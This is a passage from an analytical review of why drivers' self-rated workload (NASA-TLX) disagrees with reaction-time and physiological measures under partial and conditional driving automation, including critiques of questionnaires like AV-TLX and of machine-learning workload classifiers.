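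Either error could make the rating disagree with the reaction times, but timing does not explain the disagreement very well in the studies where this can be checked. In the Dutch experiment, the questionnaire covered ten minutes and the DRT only the last five. That mismatch would matter only if the first half of the automated drives had been much easier than the second. The drivers rated their mental demand before the DRT began and again after it, and the two averages differed by only 4.5 points, while the owners' scores differed by 22.9 points between manual and automated driving.

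The hour-long simulator experiment on fatigue is a stronger test of the role of memory, because drivers rated the drive every ten minutes and had little time to forget. Poor memory cannot explain why their ratings did not reflect the slower braking with automation in two of the later blocks.

Timing affects how far a result applies. If Saxby and colleagues had left out their 50-minute groups, they would have concluded that automation makes no difference to ratings.

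Asking more often means interrupting the driver during the drive, as Bend and colleagues note, and the interruption gives a supervising driver something extra to do. Solís-Marcos and colleagues kept drives short and asked straight after each one, which limits forgetting without interrupting anyone. However, short drives can't be used to study the slow changes that long drives bring.

### Ratings without a fixed reference point

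The NASA-TLX scale doesn't define what a 40 feels like, so drivers have to supply their own standard, perhaps the previous drive, their daily commute, or what they expected of a car that steers itself.

These personal standards are probably one reason why ratings differ so much between people. Bend and colleagues had 50 people manually drive an easy and a hard set of simulated roads and rate the workload of each set. Stable differences between drivers accounted for about 89 per cent of the variation in ratings that road difficulty did not explain. Some of those differences may reflect real differences in workload, since the same road is harder for some people than for others, but a rating does not show whether a driver is working harder or tends to give higher numbers.

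Comparing each driver's own ratings in the two modes removes most of this variation, but comparing separate groups does not. Suppose 26 people take part and their ratings vary as they did in Bend and colleagues' study. If everyone drives in both modes, the standard error of the difference is about 0.09 of the standard deviation between people. If 13 drive by hand and 13 use automation, it is about 0.39.

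The studies that Vasta and Biondi tabulated differ in the way this predicts.

| Design | Manual rated harder | No difference | Level 2 rated harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same drivers in both modes (12 studies) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Separate groups (7 comparisons in 5 studies) | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Low precision is enough to explain the second row, but the first row may also reflect exaggeration. A driver who rates Autopilot just after a manual drive can hardly avoid comparing the two, and may exaggerate the difference because the comparison is obviously the point of the study. Drivers in separate groups don't have that temptation. Vasta and Biondi found no significant effect of study design on workload (p = 0.321), but their test combined ratings with reaction times and body signals, so it provides little evidence about ratings alone.

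The order of the drives can also affect ratings. The nine car-company employees on the British motorways rated their workload about five points lower on their second drive with Autopilot than on their first. A drop like that would look like a benefit of automation if an experiment always put the manual drive first, and like a drawback if it always put the automated drive first. Bend and colleagues found no significant effect of order on ratings, but their drivers did the same familiar job twice, and people trying automation for the first time have more to get used to. The Dutch experiment put its four drives in random order, so a simple order effect is unlikely to explain the fall in ratings.

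Owners of automated cars may rate workload by a different standard. Someone who uses Autopilot every day might find a manual drive on a busy ring road tiresome and rate its workload higher than other people would. The Dutch figures allow a rough test of this, because both groups drove the same roads.

| Busy road, raw TLX | Owners | Novices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 48.3 | 42.6 | +5.7 |
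| Automated | 24.3 | 42.9 | −18.6 |

The owners rated the manual drive higher, but that accounts for only about a quarter of the gap between the groups. Most of the gap comes from their lower ratings of the automated drive. The split was similar on the quiet road, where the owners' ratings were 2.4 points higher for the manual drive and 14.5 points lower for the automated one. With so few drivers, the differences in the manual ratings could be due to chance.

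Experienced drivers can report a higher workload than beginners, even though skill should make driving easier. In Young and Stanton's simulator tests of automated driving, as reported by Heikoop and colleagues, novices rated the workload at 11 per cent, learners at 13, expert drivers at 20 and advanced drivers at 24. The experienced drivers may have supervised the automation more thoroughly or held it to a stricter standard, but the ratings alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

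One remedy for drivers using the scale differently would be to give them a common reference point. Before the first drive, each person could do an easy and a hard memory task in the parked car and rate both. The researcher could then place the driving ratings between those two scores, which would make drivers easier to compare. This would not correct the ratings of a driver who exaggerates the difference between manual and automated driving.

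### Trust, novelty and liking

A driver's opinion of the car could change a workload rating directly, because being driven by a car one likes feels easy. Trust in the car may also lead the driver to check it less, in which case a low rating is accurate.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, tested 48 people who had never used an automated vehicle. A simulator drove itself at Level 2 for half an hour while videos played on a tablet in the centre of the steering wheel. At irregular intervals a picture of a pedestrian appeared, and the driver had to brake within 2.1 seconds. The researchers split the drivers into two groups at the average score on a 21-question scale of trust in automation.

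| Rating out of 10 | High trust | Low trust | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.8 | 5.6 | 0.003 |
| Effort | 4.0 | 5.6 | 0.020 |
| Physical demand | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| Raw TLX | 4.2 | 4.9 | 0.032 |

The trusting drivers rated the drive as easier, but they braked later (p = 0.016) and missed more pedestrians (p = 0.004). Both groups used the same automation, so neither the removal of steering nor physical demand can explain why the ratings and performance disagreed.

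Where the drivers looked explains much of the result. The trusting drivers watched the videos for longer, and drivers who looked at the road ahead for longer braked more accurately. In the first ten minutes, the trusting drivers spent about a quarter less time looking ahead, though this fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). Their pupils were also smaller in that period, which normally indicates less mental work. The simplest explanation is that they supervised less, correctly reported a lower workload, and braked late because they were watching the videos.

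Several things limit the conclusion. Nobody assigned the drivers to trust or distrust the car, so another trait, such as a relaxed temperament, may have produced both the trust and the low ratings. Both scores also come from questionnaires, and people who tend to answer favourably will do so on both. The average and spread of the drivers' ages match those in the same team's fatigue experiment to two decimal places, so the two papers may describe the same people.

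Novelty and distrust should raise workload ratings, and in two road studies the ratings rose with automation. In the larger one, by Banks and Stanton in 2016, 32 people rated their workload at 42 per cent with a prototype that steered and controlled its own speed, and at 27 per cent when driving manually. Stapel and colleagues note that the drivers had no training with the system, carried out three lateral manoeuvres, answered interview questions and reported problems with how the automation behaved, all of which might have raised the first figure. Heikoop and colleagues add that the prototype had a head-up display and suggested when to overtake. Each person used it for only nine minutes, and Banks and Stanton suggested that the ratings may simply reflect "first-time use of the automated system."

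First-time use probably doesn't explain the whole 15-point rise. The Dutch novices were also new to automation, and they rated the two modes almost equally on the busy road. However, they had a practice drive, used a finished commercial system, and weren't asked to judge overtaking suggestions. An unreliable prototype is also harder to supervise, so some of the rise may reflect actual mental load.

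Kim, Revell and colleagues found the second increase in 2023, in *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving*. Eight people drove three Level 2 cars on motorways and in towns. Workload ratings were higher with automation, in towns, and among less experienced drivers. Supervising drivers have far more to check in towns, where there are junctions, parked cars and pedestrians, and these drivers also had to learn the controls and displays of three cars. The many ratings all came from the same eight people, and Kim and colleagues warn that the sample is small. Novelty and real demand could explain the result equally well.

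People who have used automation for longer tend to give low workload ratings. Heikoop and colleagues cite Mica Endsley's six-month study of driving a Tesla, in which she was the only subject. Her average rating was about 1.3 out of 5 in the first two months and 1.0 in the next two.

Interviews with Tesla drivers show that liking the brand isn't enough to produce low reports of workload. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) covers interviews with 103 people about Autopilot and, if they had it, FSD Beta, a Level 2 system that Tesla was still developing for ordinary streets. The respondents came from online Tesla communities, and Tesla had given early access to FSD Beta to presidents of owners' clubs and people with high safety scores. Seventy-three people described less workload with Autopilot, but 25 described more workload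 with FSD Beta, saying that they had to be ready for it to do something unsafe.

Nordhoff and colleagues didn't collect ratings here. They asked an open question about benefits and risks and counted how many people brought up workload, so the remaining drivers may have felt no change or may not have thought to mention it. About 84 of the 103 had FSD Beta, so the 25 who complained are roughly three in ten of those who could have. The contrast still suggests that liking alone doesn't explain the Dutch owners' ratings, though goodwill may have lowered them somewhat.

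In the AAA Foundation's *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation*, drivers found partial automation more exciting than manual driving but also felt more nervous. Nearly 68 per cent would use the system as much as possible, but more than 80 per cent would not feel comfortable without monitoring it closely. Nervousness falls under the frustration scale, which covers stress, and the raw TLX counts that scale towards workload. A nervous beginner can therefore get the same score as a mentally overloaded driver.

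Not having to steer doesn't guarantee a low workload rating either. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), the earlier experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, participants watching for hazards described the task as demanding and stressful. They were explicitly told to watch continuously, whereas drivers on a normal road may set themselves an easier task.

To separate drivers' opinion of a system from their mental load, researchers would have to change only the opinion. They could tell half of the novices in a study that the system seldom fails and the other half that it often does, then give everyone the same drive with a detection response task (DRT) and an eye tracker. If the reassured half gave lower ratings but looked at the road just as much and pressed the button just as fast, trust would have biased the rating. If they also looked away more, trust would have changed how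 much work they did.

### Questionnaires made for drivers

Two questionnaires adapt the NASA-TLX to driving. The older is the Driving Activity Load Index, which Annie Pauzié introduced in 2008. She dropped the question about physical demand because driving should take an experienced driver little physical effort, and split the general question about mental demand into the attention, seeing and hearing that driving requires. Dropping physical demand removes the most obvious bias in comparisons of manual with automated driving. The index is based on expert interviews and later validation studies, and its scores generally correlate with NASA-TLX scores.

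Bend and colleagues compared workload ratings with eye movements. Their 50 participants, with an average age of 23, drove a simulated electric car by hand through seven short sections of road. Independent experts had classified three sections as easy and four as hard. On average, both the ratings and the eye measures changed on the hard sections. The rating was 0.25 higher on a scale from 0 to 5 (p = 0.002), drivers blinked about 1.5 fewer times per minute, and each fixation, the pause in which the eyes rest on one spot, lasted about 12 milliseconds longer (p = 0.003).

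Among individual drivers, however, those whose ratings rose most tended to show smaller increases in fixation time, with a correlation of −0.29. Bend and colleagues infer that the index mainly captures how much there is to see, whereas longer fixations reflect thinking. That would matter for supervised driving, where much of the work is judging what the car will do next. But the inference rests on one barely significant correlation among several they tested, and it assumes that long fixations always mean deeper thought. Their participants also drove by hand throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether the index reflects the load of monitoring an automated system.

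The newer questionnaire, AV-TLX, is for Level 3 cars. In *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs*, Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and, with the help of seven experts, arranged the factors into eight groups. Nine experts then judged the draft questions, which the team cut from 23 to 19. The team reports a content validity ratio above 0.78. A question reaches about 0.78 when eight of the nine judges call it necessary.

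The questions cover topics that the NASA-TLX leaves out, such as whether the driver had enough time to take over, whether the car's decisions were easy to understand, and whether the driver could concentrate on personal activities. Seven concern takeovers and thirteen concern the automated drive, with one counted in both sets, so researchers can score the two parts separately.

Mosaferchi and colleagues tested the AV-TLX on 25 students, who spent 15 minutes in a simulator that alternated between three automated and three manual stages. During the automated stages, the students solved a Rubik's cube puzzle on a tablet. After the drive, they filled in the AV-TLX and then the NASA-TLX. Answers to the 19 questions were consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha was 0.86), and the total scores of the two questionnaires correlated at 0.6. With 25 people, the true correlation could be anywhere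 from about 0.3 to 0.8. The scales for physical demand and frustration correlated with their NASA-TLX counterparts at nearly 0.6, but those for performance and time pressure did not match at all. Mosaferchi and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the new time questions are only about takeovers.

Two questionnaires may correlate because they share the same bias. The students rated everything at the end, after a mixture of driving and being driven, so the study cannot show whether the AV-TLX score rises when the work gets harder. The study also included no reaction times, heart signals or eye movements to compare with the score.

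The wording also causes problems. One statement reads "My mental load decreased as I trusted the cars' sensors to detect the environment," so the score mixes trust with workload. Others ask whether the displays or the emergency stop button changed the driver's load, so drivers must know the cause of the change as well as its size. The scoring key is also confusing. It reverses the statements that describe high load, so a high total should mean an easy drive, yet the published total rises with the NASA-TLX. Mosaferchi and colleagues convert the average of 3.17 out of 7 to about 45 out of 100, but the answers start at 1, so the equivalent is about 36.

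The AV-TLX also cannot show whether automated driving is easier than manual driving, because its questions about takeover requests don't apply to manual driving. It has no question about constant supervision, which Level 2 requires and Level 3 does not. The Driving Activity Load Index (DALI) is better suited to comparing manual and automated driving, since its questions apply to both. A direct test would be to have the same drivers complete the DALI after manual and Level 2 drives on the same road, with a DRT running, and compare the change in DALI score with the change on the mental-demand scale of the NASA-TLX.

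## Whether drivers misjudge the effort of supervising

The explanations so far attribute the disagreement to the measures, because either the rating covers more than mental load or the slow button press means something other than high load. Stapel and colleagues attribute it to the driver's judgement instead. On their account, drivers rate their workload sincerely, but supervising feels easier than it is. If this is right, a better questionnaire would not remove the disagreement, and drivers could believe they have attention to spare for a phone when they have none.

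### What the claim assumes

The argument needs three premises:

1. Slower presses mean that supervising takes up more of the driver's capacity than driving does.
2. The rating records how much work the driver feels.
3. The rating and the press concern the same load.

If all three hold, drivers who give low ratings and react slowly are underestimating their load. Each methodological explanation denies one of the premises.

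| Explanation | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| Drivers slow down because they have too little to do | Slower presses mean more load |
| Drivers like the car and say so on the workload scale | The rating records felt work |
| Drivers use the scale by different standards | The rating records felt work |
| The score falls because steering and pedal work are gone | Both concern the same load |
| Ratings and presses draw on different mental resources | Both concern the same load |

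A sceptic can also argue that there is little to explain. The Tesla owners were the only Dutch drivers who gave clearly lower ratings with automation, and they slowed only a little.

Stapel and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on the second premise, that the owners' low workload scores did not reflect general satisfaction with the car.

### Gaps between felt and actual load

The idea of a mistaken impression comes from the psychologist Neville Stanton. Stapel and colleagues call the theory contextual attention theory, while Young and Stanton (1997), in *Automotive automation*, call it Contextual Action Theory. It describes a cycle. A situation makes demands on the driver, such as heavy traffic, and the driver has resources to meet them, such as training or a navigation aid. The driver then forms an impression of both, which may be wrong. Three kinds of gap can arise:

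- between actual and perceived demand;
- between actual and perceived resources;
- between perceived demand and perceived resources.

Any of these gaps can make the driver dissatisfied, slower or more prone to error, or lead them to give up the task. The driver then sees the result, and the cycle starts again.

Supervised automation weakens the feedback drivers get when their attention lapses. Drivers who stop paying attention while steering by hand soon see the car wander, but under supervised automation the car holds its lane, so they get no sign of the lapse.

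This example uses invented numbers to show which gap would produce low ratings with slow reactions. Suppose manual driving uses 60 of a driver's 100 units of capacity, leaving 40 for pressing the button, and the driver rates the load at 60 per cent. The table gives three possibilities with automation on.

| Driver's mistake | Supervising needs | Driver thinks it needs | Driver gives it | Capacity available | Left for the button | Felt load |
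|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimates the demand but watches closely | 70 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 30 | 40% |
| Underestimates the demand and watches less | 70 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| Overestimates the capacity available | 50 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 25 | 50% |

All three drivers rate their workload lower than in manual driving. The one who watches less is the most dangerous, but has attention to spare for the button and presses it faster. Low ratings with slow presses therefore point to one of the other two. A gap between perceived demand and perceived resources cannot explain this pattern, because a driver who feels short of resources would give a high rating.

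The driver who watches closely, investing 70 units of effort but feeling 40, poses a problem for the theory. Stapel and colleagues also adopt de Waard's account, in which people consciously perceive the effort they invest. If supervising took extra effort, the owners should have noticed. The researchers suggest that drivers may ignore the extra effort or give it little weight when they sum up a drive. In that case the rating is a poor record of what they felt, and the second premise fails.

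This problem does not arise if drivers overestimate their capacity. Stapel and colleagues lean towards this explanation and write that drivers appear to overestimate the resources they allocate. But drivers would then press the button more slowly only if their capacity dropped by more than demand did, which Stapel and colleagues doubt. The misjudgment account therefore works only if drivers either spend effort without feeling it or lose a large amount of capacity without noticing.

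Young and Stanton wanted a theory with predictive power, but this one does not predict which gap will arise or how large it will be. Almost any pair of rating and reaction time fits some combination of gaps. Poor performance alone does not show that drivers misjudged their effort. In a simulator test that Young and Stanton describe, adaptive cruise control failed to detect a braking car ahead and a third of the drivers hit it, although a side task had shown more spare capacity with the system on. Those drivers may have misjudged what the system could do rather than their own effort. In Lena Nilsson's 1995 experiment, 80 per cent of the collisions with a stationary queue happened under adaptive cruise control, and she attributed those collisions to drivers' expectations of the system, not to their workload or alertness.

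### Perceived spare capacity and takeover time

If drivers badly misjudged their own capacity, their judgments should predict little about how they perform. In *Predicting drivers’ takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025) had 57 people each do nine takeovers in a simulator of Level 3 automated driving. They varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that drivers did beforehand. The car signalled the driver to take over when it was seven seconds away from two crashed vehicles.

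After each takeover, drivers rated from 1 to 5 how demanding it was and how capable they were of handling it. Perceived spare capacity is the capability rating minus the demand rating. Takeover time ran from the request to the first deliberate movement of the wheel or a pedal. Liang and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the takeover time for each of 479 takeovers, using three sets of information.

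| Information given to the model | Average error (seconds) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 13 driver characteristics, such as age, trust and driving style | 1.00 | 1% |
| Perceived spare capacity | 0.94 | 13% |
| Both | 0.94 | 14% |

Drivers who felt they had more spare capacity took over sooner. This feeling explained more of the variation in takeover time than the 13 characteristics together, but left 87 per cent unexplained. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.98, but this is for average takeover times at each level of perceived spare capacity, and averaging cancels out differences between individual takeovers. On the fitted line, each extra point of perceived spare capacity goes with a takeover a third of a second faster, which is small compared with the typical error of nearly a second. The average time rose slightly at the highest level, possibly because some of the most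 confident drivers were overconfident, but the rise is too small to establish that.

The same data allow a rough test for bias. Traffic density had the largest effect on how much capacity drivers felt they had, followed by an anxious takeover style and trust in the automation, then the memory task. Liang and colleagues suggest that anxious drivers overestimate the demands or underestimate their ability, and that trusting drivers may do the reverse. If so, trusting drivers should take longer to take over than their felt capacity implies, and including trust in the model should improve its predictions. But adding the driver characteristics made no significant difference. Trust and anxiety may change how much capacity drivers actually have, or the predictions may be too imprecise to reveal a modest bias.

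Drivers gave these ratings after the takeover, so part of the link may be hindsight. Someone who had just reacted late could reasonably report having had little capacity. The ratings also concern the takeover, not the effort of supervising, and a Level 3 driver has nothing to supervise before a takeover.

Other researchers infer spare capacity from performance. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Müller and colleagues, who measured spare capacity by scores on a side task and found less of it, and longer reaction times, when the side task was harder. Felt and measured capacity can therefore both predict slow takeovers without agreeing with each other. Testing whether they agree would require measuring both in the same driver before the same takeover. Takeover time is also an imperfect standard, since *Multidimensional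 Assessment of Takeover Performance* notes that a faster takeover is not always a better one.

### Feeling at ease and paying attention

Finding supervision easy would be a problem if it led drivers to watch less than they think they do. The evidence from single sessions is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' simulator study, the drivers who trusted the automation more looked away more and missed more pedestrians. The Dutch owners trusted Autopilot more than the novices did (85 against 68 per cent on a trust questionnaire), but their reactions slowed less.

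The study by Strayer and colleagues followed its 30 drivers for longer, recording them on camera throughout six to eight weeks of commuting. The drivers also answered a survey every two weeks, and 20 completed all four rounds.

| Survey answer, from 1 to 5 | Start | End | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the automated systems | 3.25 | 3.75 | 0.02 |
| The systems reduce the stress of driving | 2.85 | 3.50 | 0.03 |
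| I do more things unrelated to driving with them on | 2.60 | 3.25 | 0.02 |
| I am totally focused on the road even with them on | 3.90 | 4.10 | 0.02 |
| I let my thoughts wander with them on | 3.30 | 3.30 | 0.87 |
| I get bored and sleepy with them on | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.93 |

Drivers said they were doing more things unrelated to driving and were also more focused on the road. The video supports the first claim, since texting increased from week to week (p = 0.001), as did phone use in general. Coders reviewed 297 hours of video, and for the first viewing they taped over the part of the screen that showed whether automation was on.

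This is the closest thing to a misjudgment in the study. Drivers had instructions to drive manually one day a week, and their texting increased over the weeks on those days too. On average, they texted about as much on those days as with automation on (p = 0.49). Drivers may therefore be right that they were doing more but wrong to credit the automation.

Warnings from the cars also became more frequent (p = 0.002), which Strayer and colleagues interpret as a sign that drivers were paying less attention. But the increase mostly reflects a lighter grip, because the Teslas, Volvos and Nissans issue these warnings when the driver puts too little force on the wheel. Only the Cadillac checks the driver's eyes, and only one of the 30 people drove it.

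Fidgeting, which the team treats as a possible sign of mind wandering, increased as well (p = 0.001), while drivers' reports of mind wandering did not change. Drivers may not have noticed their own inattention. But the fidgeting category also included eating, drinking and reaching for things, which become more common as any car becomes familiar.

Drivers' trust before the study did not predict how they described their attention afterwards. The correlation was 0.00 between trust and mind wandering, and 0.07 between trust and doing other things. With about 30 people, only a correlation of roughly 0.36 or more would have been significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link.

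### Self-rated and measured sleepiness

Researchers can test whether drivers are able to judge their own state by checking their sleepiness ratings against visible signs. Video coders marked yawning, heavy eyelids and nodding during the commutes. These signs did not become significantly more common over the weeks (p = 0.29), which matches the flat survey answers on boredom and sleepiness. In the test sessions, alpha activity did not differ between manual and automated driving.

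Other studies also found that drivers' reports matched objective measures, whether or not automation had an effect. Strayer and colleagues cite a road study by Weaver and colleagues (2022), who questioned drivers at intervals and found no effect of partial automation on reported mind wandering, heart rate or skin conductance. On the German test track, Level 3 automation made people sleepier, and their sleepiness ratings and alpha activity rose together. Strayer and colleagues also list Ahlström and colleagues (2021) among the studies that did find more passive fatigue with automation.

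The choice of comparison can create an apparent mismatch between self-reports and objective measures. Drivers showed significantly more signs of fatigue with automation on than during stretches when they chose to drive manually (p = 0.02), but not significantly more than on days when they were required to (p = 0.35). They tended to switch the system off in heavy traffic, rain or road works, which keep a driver awake. A researcher who compared automation only with the chosen stretches would conclude that it made people tired and that they had failed to notice.

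These are group averages, and a driver can nod off without remembering it. Still, they suggest that drivers generally have some awareness of their own condition, so any misjudgment would have to be specific to effort. Such a misjudgment is plausible because yawns and heavy eyelids are easy to notice, while watching a road and judging a car's decisions produce no bodily sign of how much attention they take. The test sessions and the commutes can't confirm this, because they measured sleepiness and attention, not felt effort.

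### What weeks of practice change

Drivers' mistaken impression of the effort might fade as they learn what supervising involves, or grow as the car becomes familiar. When the 30 drivers repeated the button task after their weeks of commuting, automation slowed their responses by less than half as much as before on the straight motorway, but by almost the same amount on the mountain motorway.

The missed vibrations tell a similar story.

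| Share of vibrations missed | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road, first session | 3% | 5% |
| Straight road, second session | 2% | 3% |
| Mountain road, first session | 4% | 6% |
| Mountain road, second session | 2% | 6% |

Drivers missed more with automation overall (p < 0.001). On the mountain road, practice halved the misses in manual driving but did not change the misses with automation. However, the effect of automation did not change significantly between sessions, and the figures are rounded to whole percentages.

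By the end, 83 per cent of drivers agreed that they could relax with the system on, and 59 per cent agreed that it reduced the stress of driving. Their reactions also suggested that the task had become easier on the straight road, but not on the mountain road. The survey did not measure stress on each road separately, so it cannot show whether drivers felt equally relaxed on both.

Drivers' choices show some awareness of difficulty. They used the automation less when coders counted more bad conditions, such as slow traffic (p < 0.001). But in the survey, they reported no significant change in whether they avoided using it on hilly or curvy roads, where the slowing persisted.

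None of this compares workload ratings with reactions. The drivers did not complete the NASA-TLX, and less stress is not the same as less mental load. The video team's "driving demand" is a count of bad conditions, not a measure of the driver's state.

The brain recordings also complicate the first premise. Theta activity, which normally rises with load, was higher while driving than in the parked car, but it did not differ between manual and automated driving (p = 0.99), and weeks of practice did not change that. It also did not differ between the straight road and the mountain road, so it was probably too coarse to detect a difference as small as the one in reaction times. Because reaction times and theta activity gave different results, a researcher who claims that the objective measure is right about load has to specify which one.

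Drivers' growing sense of ease was correct if they had learned to supervise the straight road with less effort, but misplaced if they had begun to watch less, as Strayer and colleagues believe. The button task cannot show which happened.

### Scoring a driver's prediction

A workload rating has no correct answer, so nobody can show from the rating alone that a driver is wrong. A driver's prediction of their own reaction time, however, can be checked against the measured time. In an invented example, two drivers practise the button task with feedback until they know what 500 milliseconds feels like, then predict their average reaction time before each drive. Both rate the automated drive as much easier than the manual one.

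| Driver and mode | Predicted (ms) | Actual (ms) | Error (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, manual | 480 | 490 | 10 |
| A, automated | 440 | 550 | 110 |
| B, manual | 480 | 490 | 10 |
| B, automated | 545 | 550 | 5 |

Two drivers could both rate an automated drive as easy and still respond slowly in a button task. Driver A expected automation to free some capacity and was wrong. Driver B knew that the button presses would be slower, so B's rating must reflect something else, such as relief from steering. Only A misjudged anything, although the questionnaire and the button task would disagree in the same way for both drivers.

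The comparison needs a manual drive because people may overrate themselves in every mode. Only a larger error with automation than in manual driving would be evidence that drivers misjudge the effort of supervising. Paying drivers for accurate predictions would also discourage owners from answering out of loyalty to their cars.

This test does not show why the presses slowed, so a stronger version would measure supervision directly. Drivers could predict how many of ten staged events they would notice, such as a faded lane marking or a car stopped on the hard shoulder, and the researcher would count how many they did notice. If drivers overestimated by more with automation than without it, they would have misjudged how well they supervise, regardless of how the DRT results are interpreted.

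The same approach can be applied to takeovers. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers in a simulator had a seven-second warning and afterwards rated how much more or less time they would have preferred, on a scale from −10 to +10 seconds. These ratings are preferences, but a researcher could get forecasts by asking drivers beforehand how much time they wanted and then giving them that amount. If a driver asked for four seconds and then could not get round the crash safely, the driver would have misjudged the task, and a flaw in a workload questionnaire could not explain the error.

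## Which measure a driver monitoring system should learn from

Software that estimates a driver's workload has to learn from examples. Each example pairs sensor recordings with a label, such as "high load" or "14 out of 20", and the software finds the patterns in the recordings that best predict the label. The label has to come from a source other than the recordings. Researchers have used the driver's own rating and the difficulty of the task they assigned, and they could also use reaction time or how well the driver takes over from the car.

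The choice of training label matters when the labels disagree, as they did for the Tesla owners on the busy Amsterdam ring road. Software trained on the owners' ratings would learn that Autopilot halves workload, while software trained on their button presses would learn that it raises workload slightly. If the label were the difficulty of the road, the software would learn that workload was high with or without Autopilot.

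In the machine-learning studies that Kanakapura Sriranga and colleagues reviewed, researchers took their labels from ratings and task results, or used ratings to check the software's answers. Most of the studies reported accuracies above 90 per cent. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the software matched the label, so it is only as informative as the label.

### Predicting which task a driver was given

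The simplest label to train on is the condition the experimenter assigned. Meteier, Capallera and colleagues (2021), in *Classification of Drivers' Workload Using Physiological Signals in Conditional Automation*, had 90 people sit in a Level 3 simulator for 20 minutes. Half counted backwards aloud in twos from 3,645, while the other half only watched the road. The researchers recorded heartbeat, skin conductance and breathing, and trained software to tell which group each recording came from.

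The best version, which used four-minute stretches of skin conductance and breathing, was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With half-minute stretches, the best accuracy fell to 84 per cent, so a quicker warning would be less reliable.

The drivers' ratings separated the groups much less clearly. Raw TLX averaged 4.64 out of 10 for drivers who counted and 3.90 for those who did not. If the ratings in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, guessing a driver's group from raw TLX alone would be right about 62 per cent of the time, and guessing from the mental-demand scale alone would be right about 81 per cent of the time.

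The software may have been so accurate partly because it detected talking, which affects breathing. Breathing data alone gave 88 per cent accuracy. The team later switched to a silent task so that talking could not affect the results.

A label set by the experimenter also doesn't show how the driver responded to the task. Drivers sometimes stopped counting, and the experimenter had to ask them twice, on average, to resume. The pauses were still labeled "high load".

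### The same recordings with two different labels

Meteier, De Salis and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Physiological Indicators for Assessing Workload in Conditionally Automated Driving*, trained software on both the task difficulty they had set and the participants' own ratings. Eighty people, with an average age of 24, did 15 tasks of 90 seconds each during an hour in a driving simulator. In some tasks they only watched the road. In the others they saw or heard a series of letters and pressed a button when a letter matched the previous one (the easy version) or the one three places back (the hard version). After each task they rated its mental demand from 0 to 20, and the average ratings were 2.5 for watching the road, 5.2 for the easy version and 14.3 for the hard one.

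Using skin conductance and breathing, the software identified the three levels of load with an F1 score of 0.713. For each level, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of stretches given that label that were labelled correctly, and recall, the share of stretches at that level that the software found. Random guessing among three equally common levels would score about 0.33.

When Meteier and colleagues trained the software to predict the ratings instead, its predictions were off by 3.195 points on average. Always guessing the average rating, 8.6, would give an error of 5.9 points, so the software appears to cut the error almost in half.

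Both results come only from tasks that drivers completed without a mistake. The table shows the results with all three signals when the researchers also kept tasks with lower scores.

| Lowest task score kept | F1 score for the three levels | Error in predicting ratings | Error of always guessing 8.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.519 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| 80% | 0.549 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 0.688 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
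| 95% | 0.705 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 100% | 0.710 | 3.2 | 5.9 |

With the more typical mix of good and poor performance in the first row, the software predicted ratings only slightly better than a constant guess. Meteier and colleagues suggest that drivers who lose interest in a task show weaker physiological responses, which would make their load harder to detect. That is plausible, but the filter also removed nearly all the hard tasks. The published sample sizes imply that at most 274 runs of the letter task were flawless and that about 254 of those were the easy version, which leaves no more than about 20 flawless runs of the hard version out of 480.

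To balance the three levels, the researchers added artificial examples made by an algorithm that blends real ones. Nearly all the "high load" examples behind the best F1 score must therefore be artificial. The sample sizes also suggest that the researchers added the artificial examples before setting aside the final test data. If so, the software was tested partly on blends of examples it had already seen, and the score of 0.713 is too optimistic.

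Filtering out the hard tasks leaves mostly low ratings, so 8.6 is a poor guess. On the filtered data, always guessing 10 was about one point worse than always guessing 8.6, which implies that roughly 86 per cent of the ratings were below about 9. The average rating must then have been around 4, and always guessing 2 or 3 would be off by about 3 points. By this rough reconstruction, the software did no better than always guessing one well-chosen number.

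Meteier and colleagues also compared the software with guessing the average rating for whichever task the driver was doing. With the 70 per cent filter, they report an error of 6.4 points for this method, which is worse than guessing 8.6 every time. That can hardly be right, because the three tasks had such different average ratings. Judging by the published spread of the ratings, the error should be 3 or 4 points, which would make this method more accurate than the software, whose error was 5.1 points with the same filter.

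The software had the most trouble telling the easy letter task from watching the road. Drivers rated the task twice as demanding, but their heart rates were almost the same during both. Meteier and colleagues infer that the two may cause a similar load, and that Level 3 drivers could perhaps be allowed to do easy tasks. But if the ratings are taken as the correct measure, the software failed to detect a difference that drivers felt.

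The researchers doubt the drivers' ratings and write that the software's predictions may sometimes have been more accurate. Their experiment cannot test this because it counts every difference between prediction and rating as the software's error. A test would need a third measure, such as how well the driver reacts to a hazard.

### Ratings as the guide

Other researchers give drivers' ratings priority. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) wanted to design takeover requests that adapt to the driver. They chose the NASA-TLX questionnaire as the guiding measure for their other workload data, arguing that physiological measures are hard to replicate and depend heavily on interpretation. In one of their two simulator experiments, 37 people received requests 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the car gave up control and answered the questionnaire aloud after each takeover.

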